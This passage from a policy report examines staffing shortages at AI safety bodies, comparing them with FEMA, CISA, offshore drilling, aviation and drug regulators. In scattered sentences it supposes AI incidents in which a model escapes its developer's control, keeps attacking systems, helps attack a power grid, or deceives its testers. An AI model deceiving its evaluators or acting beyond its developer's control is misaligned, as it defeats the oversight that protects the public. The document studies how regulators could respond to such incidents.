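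A similar shortage followed hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024. On 1 November, only 4% of FEMA's incident management staff were available for a new deployment, according to the GAO. The figure had risen to only 12% by the start of the next hurricane season in June 2025. Most of the others were working on earlier disasters or were unavailable for other reasons, such as leave, so a count of filled posts would not have shown the shortage.

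AI incidents could tie up a small unit in the same way. Suppose a unit has six people and handles six serious incidents a year, each occupying three people for eight weeks. If incidents arrive independently, two or more are open 24% of the time, so nobody is free to take on another for about 12 weeks a year. This happens even though an average of only 0.9 incidents are open at once, which would occupy about half the staff.

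The comparison with FEMA is limited because a developer might fix a dangerous fault in a day, while rebuilding after a hurricane can take years and FEMA has to process claims long after the storm. The response to an AI incident will take longer if copies of the model are still running elsewhere, or if the state has to decide whether the developer broke the law.

### CISA's cuts and rehiring

CISA helps federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, defend against cyberattacks. It had roughly 3,400 employees in January 2025. By November 2026 its staff had shrunk by nearly 1,000, or almost three in ten, according to figures from a congressional hearing that MeriTalk reported.

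On 25 November the White House announced that it had waived hiring limits for CISA. The agency had already added more than 200 "mission-critical" people and expected to hire over 400 more in the coming months. The White House evidently considered CISA too small for its present work, though it could still think that some of the cuts were right. The administration said that restructuring would return CISA to its main responsibilities, and on that view some of the lost jobs were unnecessary and the agency doesn't need all 1,000 people back.

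In June 2026, months before the announcement, CISA was already preparing to hire more people after a year of cuts (DiMolfetta, 2026, *White House cyber office hire triggers leadership changes inside infrastructure security agency*). If it added the 200 between then and late November, it gained about 40 a month. At that pace, the next 400 would take ten months, until about September 2027. The waiver may speed up hiring, but it can't shorten candidates' notice periods.

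Hiring 600 people would still leave CISA about 400 to 600 below its January 2025 headcount. The White House didn't say how the hiring would affect total staff. The shortfall would be about 600 if the drop of nearly 1,000 already accounts for the 200 new hires, and about 400 if it doesn't.

Departures will slow the recovery further. At an assumed annual turnover of 10%, CISA would lose 120 of its 2,400 employees in six months, so 400 hires in that time would increase its staff by only 280.

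Experience takes longer to replace than headcount. A new analyst may know how to investigate a break-in but not which engineer to call at a particular water company, or whether that company's last report was reliable. New analysts have to learn this from experienced colleagues. If each of 400 recruits needed one day a week of a colleague's time for six months, training would occupy the equivalent of 80 full-time employees. CISA would therefore have less capacity at first than a trained workforce of the same size, and a major attack during those months would interrupt the training.

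The agency also lacked a permanent head while it was rebuilding, and in November the administration was still looking for one, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*. President Trump had nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir. The same shake-up removed one of the two White House officials who were reportedly taking more control of CAISSI, so the testing center may also have to adjust to new instructions.

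CISA could recruit from a large profession, since companies, banks and the armed forces all employ cybersecurity specialists. If an AI testing unit of 40 lost three in ten of its staff, it would need only 12 replacements, but far fewer people can test AI systems than can work in cybersecurity. The 12 who left would be among the most likely candidates, but they might not want to return.

### Borrowing staff for an AI incident

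American states lend each other people and equipment through the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, created in 1996. If a wildfire exceeds a state's resources, another state can send firefighting equipment, and the state with the fire pays for it afterwards. The system works because a disaster usually leaves most of the country untouched, so a fire in California does not increase the demand for firefighters in Illinois.

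A dangerous fault in a widely used AI model could create work in every state on the same day. The developer would have to report the incident in California, Illinois and, from January 2027, New York, and each state would want to keep its own specialists. CAISI and Britain's AISI might also be examining the model. This simultaneous demand is a stronger objection to relying on borrowed AI staff than the shortage of specialists, because even a larger group would be busy everywhere at once.

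Much of the response, however, wouldn't need AI specialists. If a model helped someone attack a power grid, the state would have to warn hospitals, find generators and keep the public informed. Emergency staff know how to do this whether a storm or software caused the failure. With a few days of training, borrowed staff could also log reports, check that they were complete and answer calls from the public.

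Generalist emergency managers, even experienced ones, could not judge whether the developer had regained control of the model, whether the developer's explanation matched the technical records, or whether other companies' models had the same fault. If they got this wrong, they might end the response while the model was still attacking other systems. Ten more generalists would help less here than one person who had investigated such models before.

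The federal government's U.S. Tech Force hired nearly 500 engineers from the private sector in less than a year, according to the White House. Some of them could probably help reconstruct what happened on a company's computers. But a good software engineer doesn't necessarily know how a model might deceive its testers, and people who do are scarce enough that NIST has used direct-hire authority to recruit them.

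The states could reduce the shortage by sharing the analysis. One team could study the developer's technical evidence and send its conclusions to all three states, which would then make their own decisions about warnings and penalties. The different deadlines might help, because California may receive a report up to 12 days after Illinois and New York, which could have finished a first assessment by then.

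Confidentiality rules make this harder. California's law lets Cal OES send incident reports to the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", a phrase that doesn't clearly include agencies in other states. New York's office may share reports with other government agencies after considering certain factors, according to Mondaq. The states would do better to settle these questions before the first serious incident.

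Payment also needs to be agreed in advance. Even after 30 years of the disaster compact, Cal OES needed a mid-year budget change, with 30 days' notice, to process repayments from states it had helped. In 2026 the governor proposed letting the Department of Finance make the change and notify the legislature within ten days.

A reserve of AI specialists, similar to FEMA's reservists, could provide some extra capacity. University researchers and former government testers might agree to work for several weeks after a serious incident in return for a yearly retainer. The reserve would have to be much larger than the number of people needed for an incident. If only 12% were free, as at FEMA in June 2025, a reserve of 30 would supply three or four people. The share might be higher if reservists were rarely called up, but those who owned shares in the company involved could not work on the incident.

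Security checks and training have to be completed before an incident. In the example hire, vetting alone takes 60 days, so a specialist who started the process on the day of an incident would probably arrive after the most urgent decisions had been made. Two exercises a year, using the actual reporting forms and secure computers, would also show which reserve members still respond when called.

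## Staff shortages in technical regulators

Technical regulators have the same basic hiring problem as AI safety bodies, because the companies they supervise want the same specialists. In offshore drilling, the US Congress funded new posts and raised some salaries. The drilling regulator employed a third more inspectors within about two years of the Deepwater Horizon disaster, but six years after the disaster, inspectors still didn't have to pass an exam. In aviation, Congress had manufacturers' employees do part of the checking. In drug review, it made companies pay for more reviewers.

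### Offshore drilling before the blowout

On 20 April 2010 the crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig lost control of a well in the Gulf of Mexico. The accident killed 11 people and released about 4.9 million barrels of oil. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), a bureau of the Interior Department, supervised offshore drilling at the time. Lewis, Kendall and Suh, three senior Interior officials, reviewed its work that summer. In *Report to Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar* (2010), they counted 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, or one for every 54, compared with five inspectors for 23 facilities in the Pacific.

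The law required inspectors to inspect every facility once a year and make some unannounced visits. Each Gulf inspector therefore had more than one facility to visit per working week, and some also had to investigate accidents. In 2009 inspectors worked alone on 41% of inspections. Sending two people to every facility would have required each inspector to make 109 visits a year.

Since the early 1980s the bureau's staff had shrunk by 36% while offshore oil production had risen by 185%, according to a 2007 consultants' study that Lewis and colleagues cite. The New Orleans district received 71% more requests to approve changes to wells in 2009 than in 2005, and its on-call engineer took 15 to 20 calls a week outside office hours. On-call engineers couldn't open the permit database from home. Some companies telephoned one district office after another until an engineer approved their request.

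The inspectors had no formal training programme. Recruits learned from experienced colleagues, and a manager or the training inspector decided when recruits could work alone. Almost half of the inspectors surveyed thought their training was insufficient, and some relied on company representatives to explain the equipment they were inspecting. Pay was also limited, because an ordinary inspector could rise no higher than GS-11, one grade below the level of experience that CAISI asked for in the lower of its two testing jobs. Each Gulf district had only one lead inspector and one supervisory inspector above that grade.

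President Obama's commission on the spill judged the inspectors' knowledge more harshly. *Rig Inspectors Had Vast Gaps in Knowledge, Oil Spill Panel Finds* (Hammer, 2010) reported that commissioners were shocked that inspectors generally knew little or nothing about lining and sealing a well. William Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, said regulators had "failed utterly to keep abreast" of deepwater technology, according to Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010).

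### Problems that more inspectors would not have solved

A larger staff would have found more violations, but the fines were too low to deter companies. The maximum was $35,000 per violation per day, while many operators spent between $500,000 and $1 million a day running a facility. In 2009 inspectors issued 2,298 violation notices, but the bureau referred only 87 for fines and collected $919,000 that year. Orders to stop work at a facility cost companies far more, and inspectors issued 121 of them in the Gulf.

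District managers could also withdraw an inspector's violation notice at a company's request, and an inspector who disagreed could not appeal. In the survey by Lewis and colleagues, 42% of inspectors said headquarters did not give them enough direction and support. One inspector issued several notices on his first day on a platform, and the company complained about his behaviour before he got back to the office.

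Many inspectors had worked in the industry or had relatives there, because the bureau preferred recruits who already knew the equipment. One inspector arrived at a facility to find that the operator had flown in the inspector's brother to act as its compliance officer. The inspector refused to inspect the facility until someone else replaced his brother.

MMS also had conflicting duties, since it sold drilling leases and collected the government's revenue from them while enforcing safety rules. In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill concluded that this combination caused "a confusion of goals" and made the bureau more open to outside pressure (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*). In *Safety is not proprietary*, a chapter of its final report, the commission called for better government oversight but considered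 a change in the industry's safety culture more important.

The Pacific region's experience suggests that more inspectors alone might not have solved the Gulf's inspection problems. The Pacific had more than ten times as many inspectors per facility as the Gulf, as well as laptops and consistent written procedures, but its staff still complained that inspections emphasized quantity over quality.

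Lewis and colleagues reviewed the whole inspection programme, not the causes of the blowout, so their figures don't show that a bigger bureau would have prevented it. Inspectors' lack of knowledge probably mattered more than their number. An extra inspector who didn't understand how to seal a well would have been unlikely to notice a crew doing it badly.

### Hiring after the blowout

The Interior Department abolished MMS in 2010 and by October 2011 had split its offshore work between two bureaus, one for leasing and one for safety. The safety bureau, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), took over the inspectors. GAO's *Oil and Gas* (2014) shows how their number grew:

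| Fiscal year | Average number of inspectors | Hired | Recruitment, relocation or retention payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 66.5 | 6 | 0 |
| 2011 | 74.5 | 28 | 0 |
| 2012 | 89.0 | 21 | 1 |

This growth probably came from new posts and the money to fill them, since higher pay can't explain it. A 25% rise in basic pay took effect in April 2012 for geologists, geophysicists and petroleum engineers in the Gulf, but it did not cover inspectors. The bureau gave only one inspector a recruitment payment in three years.

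Hiring inspectors and petroleum engineers took more than twice the federal target of 80 days. Among those who started between October 2012 and March 2013, the average was 182 days for inspectors and 197 for petroleum engineers, measured over the same span as the target. The Interior Department reported meeting the target on average across all its jobs in 2012, but some of its records were clearly wrong, showing hiring times of zero or one day.

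Turnover among BSEE inspectors was 10.1% in fiscal 2012. By the earlier vacancy formula, about 4.8% of posts would have been empty at any time if each took 182 days to fill. For onshore petroleum engineers at the Bureau of Land Management, also part of Interior, turnover was 21.7% and hiring took 126 days, which gives 7.0%. Even rates this low can disrupt field offices, some of which had only one or two people in a given job. Of 20 offices with inspector vacancies, 13 told GAO that they had done fewer inspections as a result, and nine that their inspections had been less thorough.

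GAO also estimated that with 14 more people inspecting production facilities, the bureau could visit all or nearly all such facilities in the Gulf in fiscal 2012. With 28 more, it could also have made extra visits to some high-risk facilities. The Interior Department objected that the analysis was limited. The analysis also counts only visits, so it can't show whether the new inspectors noticed more dangers than the old ones.

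### Did higher pay keep people?

Between 2012 and 2014, the number of staff receiving retention payments at the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement and the Bureau of Land Management rose from 14 to 346. For fiscal 2015 and 2016, the government approved pay rates up to 35% above basic pay for some oil and gas specialists in 11 states. According to GAO's *Oil and Gas Oversight* (2016), officials said vacancies became easier to fill, but they also credited a downturn in the oil industry, which had reduced companies' hiring. The Interior Department never evaluated how much of the improvement came from pay.

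GAO attempted its own estimate, using records of about 29,000 federal employees hired into similar jobs between 2003 and 2014. Each additional $1,000 of pay was associated with 2% lower odds of leaving. If that held for larger amounts, $20,000 more would cut the odds by a third, enough to lower turnover from 10% to about 7%. Employees were also more likely to leave when the energy market was doing well. These associations may not be causal, since managers may give extra pay to people who differ in other ways from those who don't get it.

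The pay exceptions also caused a problem inside the department. The Bureau of Land Management obtained the 35% rate for its natural resource specialists. The offshore leasing bureau did not request it for its biologists, who do similar work, because its regional managers didn't know they could. The two bureaus could therefore compete for the same people, with one offering a third more pay. The parent department had put the requests together but hadn't asked the bureaus to agree on which jobs to include.

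Training improved more slowly than staff numbers. In 2010 two oversight bodies recommended certifying offshore inspectors, but in 2016 BSEE's training still had no exam or certificate, and the bureau had six full-time training staff, compared with 59 at the Bureau of Land Management. From 2013, the Bureau of Land Management also required inspectors who resigned within two years of certification to repay the cost of their training, about $48,000. Such a rule would have less effect on an AI specialist, whose new employer could easily cover the repayment.

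### The offshore regulator in 2026

The two offshore bureaus have lost much of their later staff growth. Northey and Stevenson reported from federal personnel data that the bureaus together employed about 1,500 people under President Biden and about 1,000 in 2026. The Trump administration has proposed reducing the total to 874, which it describes as a 20% cut. That implies a starting total of about 1,090 rather than 1,000, perhaps because the budget figure covers authorised posts and the 1,000 covers people at work.

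On 10 July 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order merging the two bureaus into a Marine Minerals Administration (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The merger reverses the main structural reform that followed the blowout. In *Department of the Interior Begins Transition to Marine Minerals Administration* (2026), the department promised to keep all existing safety protections.

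The totals don't show how many inspectors remain. *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, from Rep. Huffman's office, reports that Burgum told a congressional hearing in May that he wanted "more inspectors" and was moving communications, computing and personnel staff into his own office. Some of the decline may therefore be support staff who now work elsewhere in the department. But the safety bureau's top official in Alaska wrote in 2025 that cuts had left his office "below sustainable levels", and the administration put him on leave after his comment made news. The new agency also has more work because a 2025 law requires more lease sales and the government wants to start mining the seabed.

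Walter Cruickshank, a former acting head of the leasing bureau, told Northey and Stevenson that the split had put a safety official in the department's regular senior meetings. Before the split, safety had mostly come up after an accident. He thought a merged agency could still give safety priority if its leaders wanted to.

### Aircraft certification by the manufacturer's staff

An airline can't fly a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that the design meets its safety rules. The FAA delegates part of the checking to the manufacturer under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The FAA decides which questions to review itself, and selected employees of the manufacturer check the remaining drawings, calculations and tests on its behalf. The FAA then issues the certificate.

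Delegation can save a regulator many posts. In a hypothetical example, a design needs 100,000 hours of checking and one employee has 1,500 productive hours a year.

| Who does the checking | Regulator's hours | Regulator's staff for one year |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator checks everything | 100,000 | 67 |
| The company checks 90%; the regulator rechecks a tenth of that | 19,000 | 13 |
| The company checks 90%; the regulator rechecks a fiftieth of that | 11,800 | 8 |

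Most of the staff saving comes from delegation itself. Cutting rechecks from a tenth to a fiftieth saves only five more people but leaves the regulator with little independent knowledge of the company's work. The regulator also needs experts in every subject it delegates, because someone has to choose what to recheck and understand the answers.

#### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a sensor gave a false reading. A report by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic majority staff blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of openness, along with "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (House Transportation Committee, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020).

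Some of the FAA's failures on the 737 MAX happened even though its specialists had seen the problems. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) reported that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". Hiring more specialists wouldn't have helped if managers had overruled them too.

A review by the FAA, NASA and several foreign aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about the MCAS software, or been involved enough, to judge Boeing's work on it independently. A larger staff might have asked more questions, but it would still have relied on Boeing to explain how the design had changed. The review also found that extensive delegation doesn't have to reduce safety if the regulator stays properly engaged.

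The rules had gaps too. Peter DeFazio, the House committee's chairman, said the aircraft was "compliant and not safe", Good Morning America reported. More inspectors would not solve this problem, because each of them would approve a design that met an inadequate rule.

Delegation also puts the company's employees in a difficult position. The Senate Commerce Committee described a man named Kucera who had to prepare General Electric engines for tests and also conduct those tests on the FAA's behalf. He said this "would cross a line that should not be crossed". Boeing's production staff described "relentless" pressure to meet the 737 MAX schedule. People who check their own employer's work need protection from the managers who set the deadlines.

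#### The defence of delegation, and what Congress changed

FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX* reported that an expert committee appointed by Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao defended the system and warned that radical changes could damage the collaboration and expertise behind aviation's safety record. Commercial flying had become very safe under delegation, and a manufacturer's engineers usually know its design better than anyone in government. Chao's department is the FAA's parent, so her committee was no more neutral than the House majority.

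The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 let the FAA keep delegating certification work to manufacturers, but with limits. The FAA must approve each employee a manufacturer chooses to do this work, and managers who interfere with those employees can be fined. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, as MCAS did. For critical features, the FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it can delegate the safety assessment. The law also authorised money to recruit and keep technical specialists.

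Most of these changes deal with information and independence, and staffing is a smaller part of the law. That fits the findings on the 737 MAX, where the agency's experts lacked either the facts or their managers' support.

The FAA still uses delegation to free its own staff. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX. In September 2025 it gave part of this work back to Boeing, and the two began issuing certificates in alternate weeks. The agency said its inspectors could then spend more time watching how Boeing built the aircraft. Issuing these certificates is easier to delegate than approving a new design, because the inspector compares each aircraft with a design that the FAA has already approved.

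### Drug companies pay for their own reviewers

In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge companies that apply to sell new medicines. In return, the agency had to meet deadlines for reviewing the applications (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2004, *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*). Congress renews the arrangement every five years, and the current version runs until September 2027.

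The fees paid for a large increase in staff. By 2002 they covered the salaries of more than 1,000 FDA employees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002) concluded that the money had let the agency hire more reviewers, which got new drugs to patients sooner. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The statistical study described earlier also linked faster approvals to more staff, regardless of how their salaries were funded.

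Approval times for biological products, such as vaccines, went up and down despite the extra money. GAO also found that the arrangement had contributed to heavier workloads, higher turnover and less training for reviewers. Reviewers with a deadline can postpone a training course more easily than an application. GAO also found that a smaller share of the agency's funds was available for its other activities.

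In the first ten years of the fees, the FDA's ability to approve drugs grew faster than its ability to monitor them afterwards. Congress tried to correct part of this imbalance in 2002. The fees for the next five years came to about $1.2 billion, up from $700 million over the previous five. They included money to double the number of staff who monitor drugs after approval, to 200, according to HealthDay's *FDA Approving, Recalling Drugs at a Faster Pace*.

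#### Did faster reviews let through unsafe drugs?

Critics point to drugs withdrawn for safety reasons. GAO found that the share of recently approved drugs that were withdrawn had risen since 1992, but that the size of the increase depended on the years compared. According to BioCentury's *GAO reports on PDUFA* (2002), the FDA replied that the increase appeared only in one four-year period and that the numbers were too small to be reliable. The agency's drug centre later published a withdrawal rate slightly above the rate before the fees, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Drug Withdrawal Rate In Post-User Fee Era Higher Than Pre-PDUFA*.

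The FDA had a point that small numbers can mislead. Suppose it approves 140 new drugs in four years and would normally expect three withdrawals. Chance alone would produce six or more in about 8% of such periods, and the danger would seem to have doubled. Withdrawals can also rise because the agency monitors drugs better or becomes more cautious about old approvals.

In 1998 Public Citizen, a campaign group that had long criticised the fees, surveyed the doctors who review drug applications. The doctors reported that they had opposed 27 drugs approved in the previous three years (Lurie, 2002, *GAO Report Backs Link Between Drug User Fees and Higher Rate of Drug Withdrawals*). As with the FAA's overruled experts, the concern is that a regulator can pay for more specialists and then ignore their advice. The survey doesn't show that the 27 drugs were dangerous, since senior officials sometimes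 have good reason to disagree with a reviewer.

Carpenter later found more serious warnings on drugs approved just before a deadline. This is stronger evidence, and it points to the deadlines as the cause. A state that charges AI developers, as New York will, could collect a steady income from fees without setting deadlines, and so let its staff spend longer on difficult cases.

#### What fees protect

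In March 2025 the FDA's parent, the Department of Health and Human Services, announced that it would cut about 3,500 full-time jobs at the agency, but said the cuts would not affect drug reviewers or inspectors. Fees thus gave reviewers some protection, but did not protect all the staff the reviewers relied on. If a department dismisses the people who manage contracts, computers or meetings, specialists have to do that work themselves.

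To avoid relying entirely on companies, the fee law also lets the FDA collect the fees only if Congress keeps the agency's ordinary funding above a set minimum. Without such a rule, a government could use the fees to replace its own contribution and leave the regulator no larger than before. *Oil spill commission calls for urgent overhaul of offshore drilling practices*, from the trade publication PI Process Instrumentation, reports a similar case for offshore drilling fees after the 2010 spill, quoting the argument that it is "only fair that industry" should pay for government oversight.

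### When these remedies could work for AI

More money let the FDA add staff quickly, partly because it could recruit from large professions, including medicine, pharmacology and statistics. Far fewer people can test advanced AI models. If several governments got more money at once, they might mostly hire testers from one another, as happened when at least two AI Office staff moved to AISI in London. New money would do more if some of it paid for training. The offshore regulator put recruitment first, and its inspectors still had no certification programme six years after the blowout.

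Pay exceptions would also have less effect. In North Dakota, oil companies offered new engineers at least twice what a mid-level government engineer earned, while the top of Anthropic's salary range is more than four times the maximum in CAISI's February 2026 job notice. A 35% increase would raise CAISI's maximum to about $266,000, still well below the $320,000 minimum of Anthropic's range. Such an increase might keep staff who already want to stay in government, but it probably wouldn't attract many other people.

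The oil downturn suggests a cheaper approach, which is for a regulator to keep authorised posts and money in reserve and recruit when companies cut back. AI companies were still growing fast in 2026, but even in a boom a company may close a research team. A unit that needs six months to approve and advertise a post would miss the chance to hire the team's members.

Delegation needs a capable regulator. The FAA's experience suggests three conditions for an AI body that relies on companies' own tests, or on private auditors:

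- The company has to report every important change to the model after testing.
- The government needs its own specialists in each subject that it delegates, with enough time to repeat some of the tests.
- A manager who overrules those specialists should have to record the reasons where an outside inspector can read them.

All three regulators also had powers that some AI bodies lack. An offshore inspector could stop work on a platform, and the FAA and FDA could keep a product off the market. Companies wanted these agencies to have enough staff, because a slow review delayed their income. AISI and its American counterpart can't block a release. If they are short of staff, an AI company can launch without their results, so it has less reason to support a bigger budget or pay a fee. The EU's AI Office is closer to the older regulators, since it can demand information and impose fines.

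The older regulators also had established tests. Offshore inspectors had a list of more than 800 possible violations, the FAA has detailed design standards, and drug companies must run clinical trials with agreed methods. A new employee can learn these methods and soon take on a predictable number of cases. No comparable standard exists for deciding whether an AI model is safe enough to release, so an AI body's new recruits may spend much of their first year designing tests. A manager who promises the legislature a fixed number of evaluations per new post will probably have to revise the figure.

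## Borrowed staff, contractors and outside auditors

Getting outside help isn't always faster than hiring. Britain's science department chose an organisation to find and pay AI specialists 26 days after its first public notice, but the European Commission took almost a year to appoint a panel of 60 experts. A government's own staff also have to spend time choosing outsiders, instructing them and checking their work.

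### Guest researchers and non-profit partners at NIST

In December 2025, CAISI offered outside experts guest researcher arrangements and non-profit collaborations as well as federal jobs. A guest researcher works on the center's projects but is usually still employed by another organisation, such as a university, so the center can add a specialist without needing an authorised post. The announcement did not include the cost, length of stay or approval time. Applicants who miss the August round for research associateships wait about six months for the next one.

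The citizenship rule on NIST's careers page applies to employees, so the center may be able to accept foreign guests. It could not normally show them classified material, and developers might object to giving a guest a version of their model with the safeguards removed. Guests can more easily build new tests or examine published models. They can also have conflicts of interest, for example if an AI company funds their university laboratory.

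NIST says the center has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit. Under this type of agreement, a federal laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but no money, so the partner needs its own funds. The center's Partnerships team has to manage such agreements as well as work on guidelines and standards.

### The US Tech Force

The Tech Force recruits mostly early-career engineers for two-year federal jobs. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) assesses applicants once and gives several agencies the same list to choose from. FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies* reported that the lists contained just over 700 candidates by April 2026, four months after the launch.

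The later stages took longer. Agencies had hired about 200 people by May, but only ten had started work. The number at work rose to about 60 in June and 500 in mid-November, half of the original goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). With a shared list, agencies don't have to advertise or do the first assessment, but each agency still has to make offers and bring people in. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said this last stage took too long.

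An agency must also fund the salaries. Military Times' *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers* (2026) gives starting pay of $125,776 for one group of Tech Force engineers, slightly above the bottom of CAISI's advertised range. Because terms last two years, half of these employees leave each year. If a unit relied entirely on them and took six months to replace each one, 20% of its posts would be empty.

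The programme also borrows managers from technology companies. They take unpaid leave and don't have to sell their shares, according to Nextgov's *Trump’s Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026). OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said he was not worried about the ethics issues. The partner companies include OpenAI and xAI, according to FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners*. A manager on leave from OpenAI would have a financial interest in a test of its models. CAISI could reasonably let such a manager improve its computer systems, but not assess models.

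### The AI Office's Scientific Panel

The European Commission opened applications for its AI Scientific Panel in June 2025 (*Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025) and named the members on 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew.

The panel's conflict-of-interest rules are stricter than those for Tech Force managers. Under the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one. They must declare relevant jobs, advisory roles and research funding from the past five years, and the Commission publishes the declarations. Members also sign a confidentiality declaration and must follow the Commission's rules on classified information.

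The Commission reimburses panel members' travel but pays them only for tasks that the AI Office requests. If each of the 60 members worked ten paid days a year, together they would contribute about 4,500 hours, roughly the work of three full-time employees. The AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre have to run the panel, including checking for conflicts of interest, assigning tasks and handling requests from national authorities.

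The European Commission says the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models. The panel can also send the AI Office a formal alert about a serious risk. According to Christoph, an alert is enough for the office to start an evaluation, which panel members can carry out.

### Paid technical contracts

The AI Office pays organisations to do larger pieces of work. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the value of the office's safety tender at €9.08 million, divided into six contracts. Five cover particular risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and the sixth covers software for testing AI agents. If all six run for three years, they will cost about €3 million a year, the same as 30 contract employees at the Commission's rates.

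The non-profit FAR.AI leads the three-year contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Its partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The AI Office's contract prices may understate what the work costs, because donors pay for some of it. Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropists, describes a $500,000 grant for tests that FAR.AI is developing under another AI Office contract, on manipulation.

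Some of the contractors have also received money from a fund that AI developers helped to set up. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists grants to SecureBio and to Nemesys Insights, a subcontractor on the same contract. The grants don't show that either group would be lenient with a developer, but the AI Office should know about them before it assigns a test.

Several governments also rely on the same few groups. SecureBio has won a contract from CAISI (SecureBio, 2026), and DSIT, Britain's science department, gave SaferAI a £63,543 contract without competition in October 2025. If a dangerous model appeared, Britain, the United States and the EU might all ask the same biologists for help at the same time.

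Choosing a contractor also takes expertise and staff time. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records a £5 million contract for Rethink Priorities UK, which beat 17 other bidders. Quality counted for 70% of the score and price for 20%, so at least some of the employees scoring the bids had to understand AI testing. If three employees each spent six hours on each of the 18 bids, the selection would have taken 324 hours.

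### One contract from instruction to decision

Suppose a new model may help users make a pathogen, and the AI Office asks the FAR.AI group to test it. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice lists tasks including workshops with the office to set risk thresholds, private tests for the Commission and red-teaming on request. This example adds the legal steps before and after the test, and all its hours are assumptions.

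| Step | AI Office hours | Contractor hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on the question and on what result would count as dangerous | 80 | 120 |
| Obtain access to the model and settle the secrecy rules | 120 | 20 |
| Build and run the tests | 40 | 900 |
| Repeat some tests and read the model's answers | 160 | 60 |
| Hear the developer's reply and decide what to do | 300 | 40 |
| Total | 700 | 1,140 |

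The contractor does 62% of the work in this example. The AI Office's largest task comes at the end, because only the Commission can require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and its lawyers and scientists have to defend that decision. Skipping the repeat tests would save the office 160 hours but leave it with little to say when the developer disputed the results.

An average contract in the tender would also pay for only four such tests a year. It is worth about €500,000 a year, which buys 5,000 hours at an assumed €100 an hour. Four tests would leave almost none of those hours for workshops or regular briefings.

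### Joint testing by Britain and the United States

In April 2024 the UK and US AI safety institutes agreed to test models together, share access to them and transfer experts, according to UK AISI. Such transfers are usually secondments, in which someone works for another organisation for a time and then returns to their original job. AISI's announcement did not say how much the transfers would cost or how long they would last.

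That November, the institutes published their first joint test, which covered Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They published another, of OpenAI's o1, in December. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, noted that the institutes partly used question sets and tasks that outside groups had built. This saves development time, although models may have seen published questions in training.

Joint testing saves staff time only if the partners divide the work. If each repeats the other's tests, they get more reliable results for about the same number of hours. Both need the developer's consent to share an unreleased model, and only people with the right clearance can discuss classified findings. Commercial conflicts of interest are less of a problem than with contractors, but both bodies depend on the same companies to grant access voluntarily.

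A partner can also publish results when the other body isn't. In July 2026 AISI published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, a month after officials had reportedly told the American center to stop issuing assessments. Kimi K3 was an open model, so this doesn't show that AISI could publish an assessment of an American company's unreleased model.

### Audits that developers pay for

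Illinois's law requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Skadden explains that the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. The auditor needs technical expertise in AI safety, but the law doesn't require a new safety test of every model, so a developer could pass by carefully following a weak safety policy.

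Nobody in government appears to have the specific job of checking these auditors. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the duties of Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general but doesn't mention approving or inspecting auditors. The state doesn't appear to have funded any posts to supervise them. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million for violations of the law, according to My Rewind 93.5, a radio station.

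CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a California law, signed in September, that requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. The agency can investigate auditors, remove them and refer cases to the attorney general, but the state's Board of Accountancy investigates those who are accountants. Illinois has no such register, but in July Skadden described it as unique in requiring independent audits of large frontier developers. So California won't require these audits unless it passes another law.

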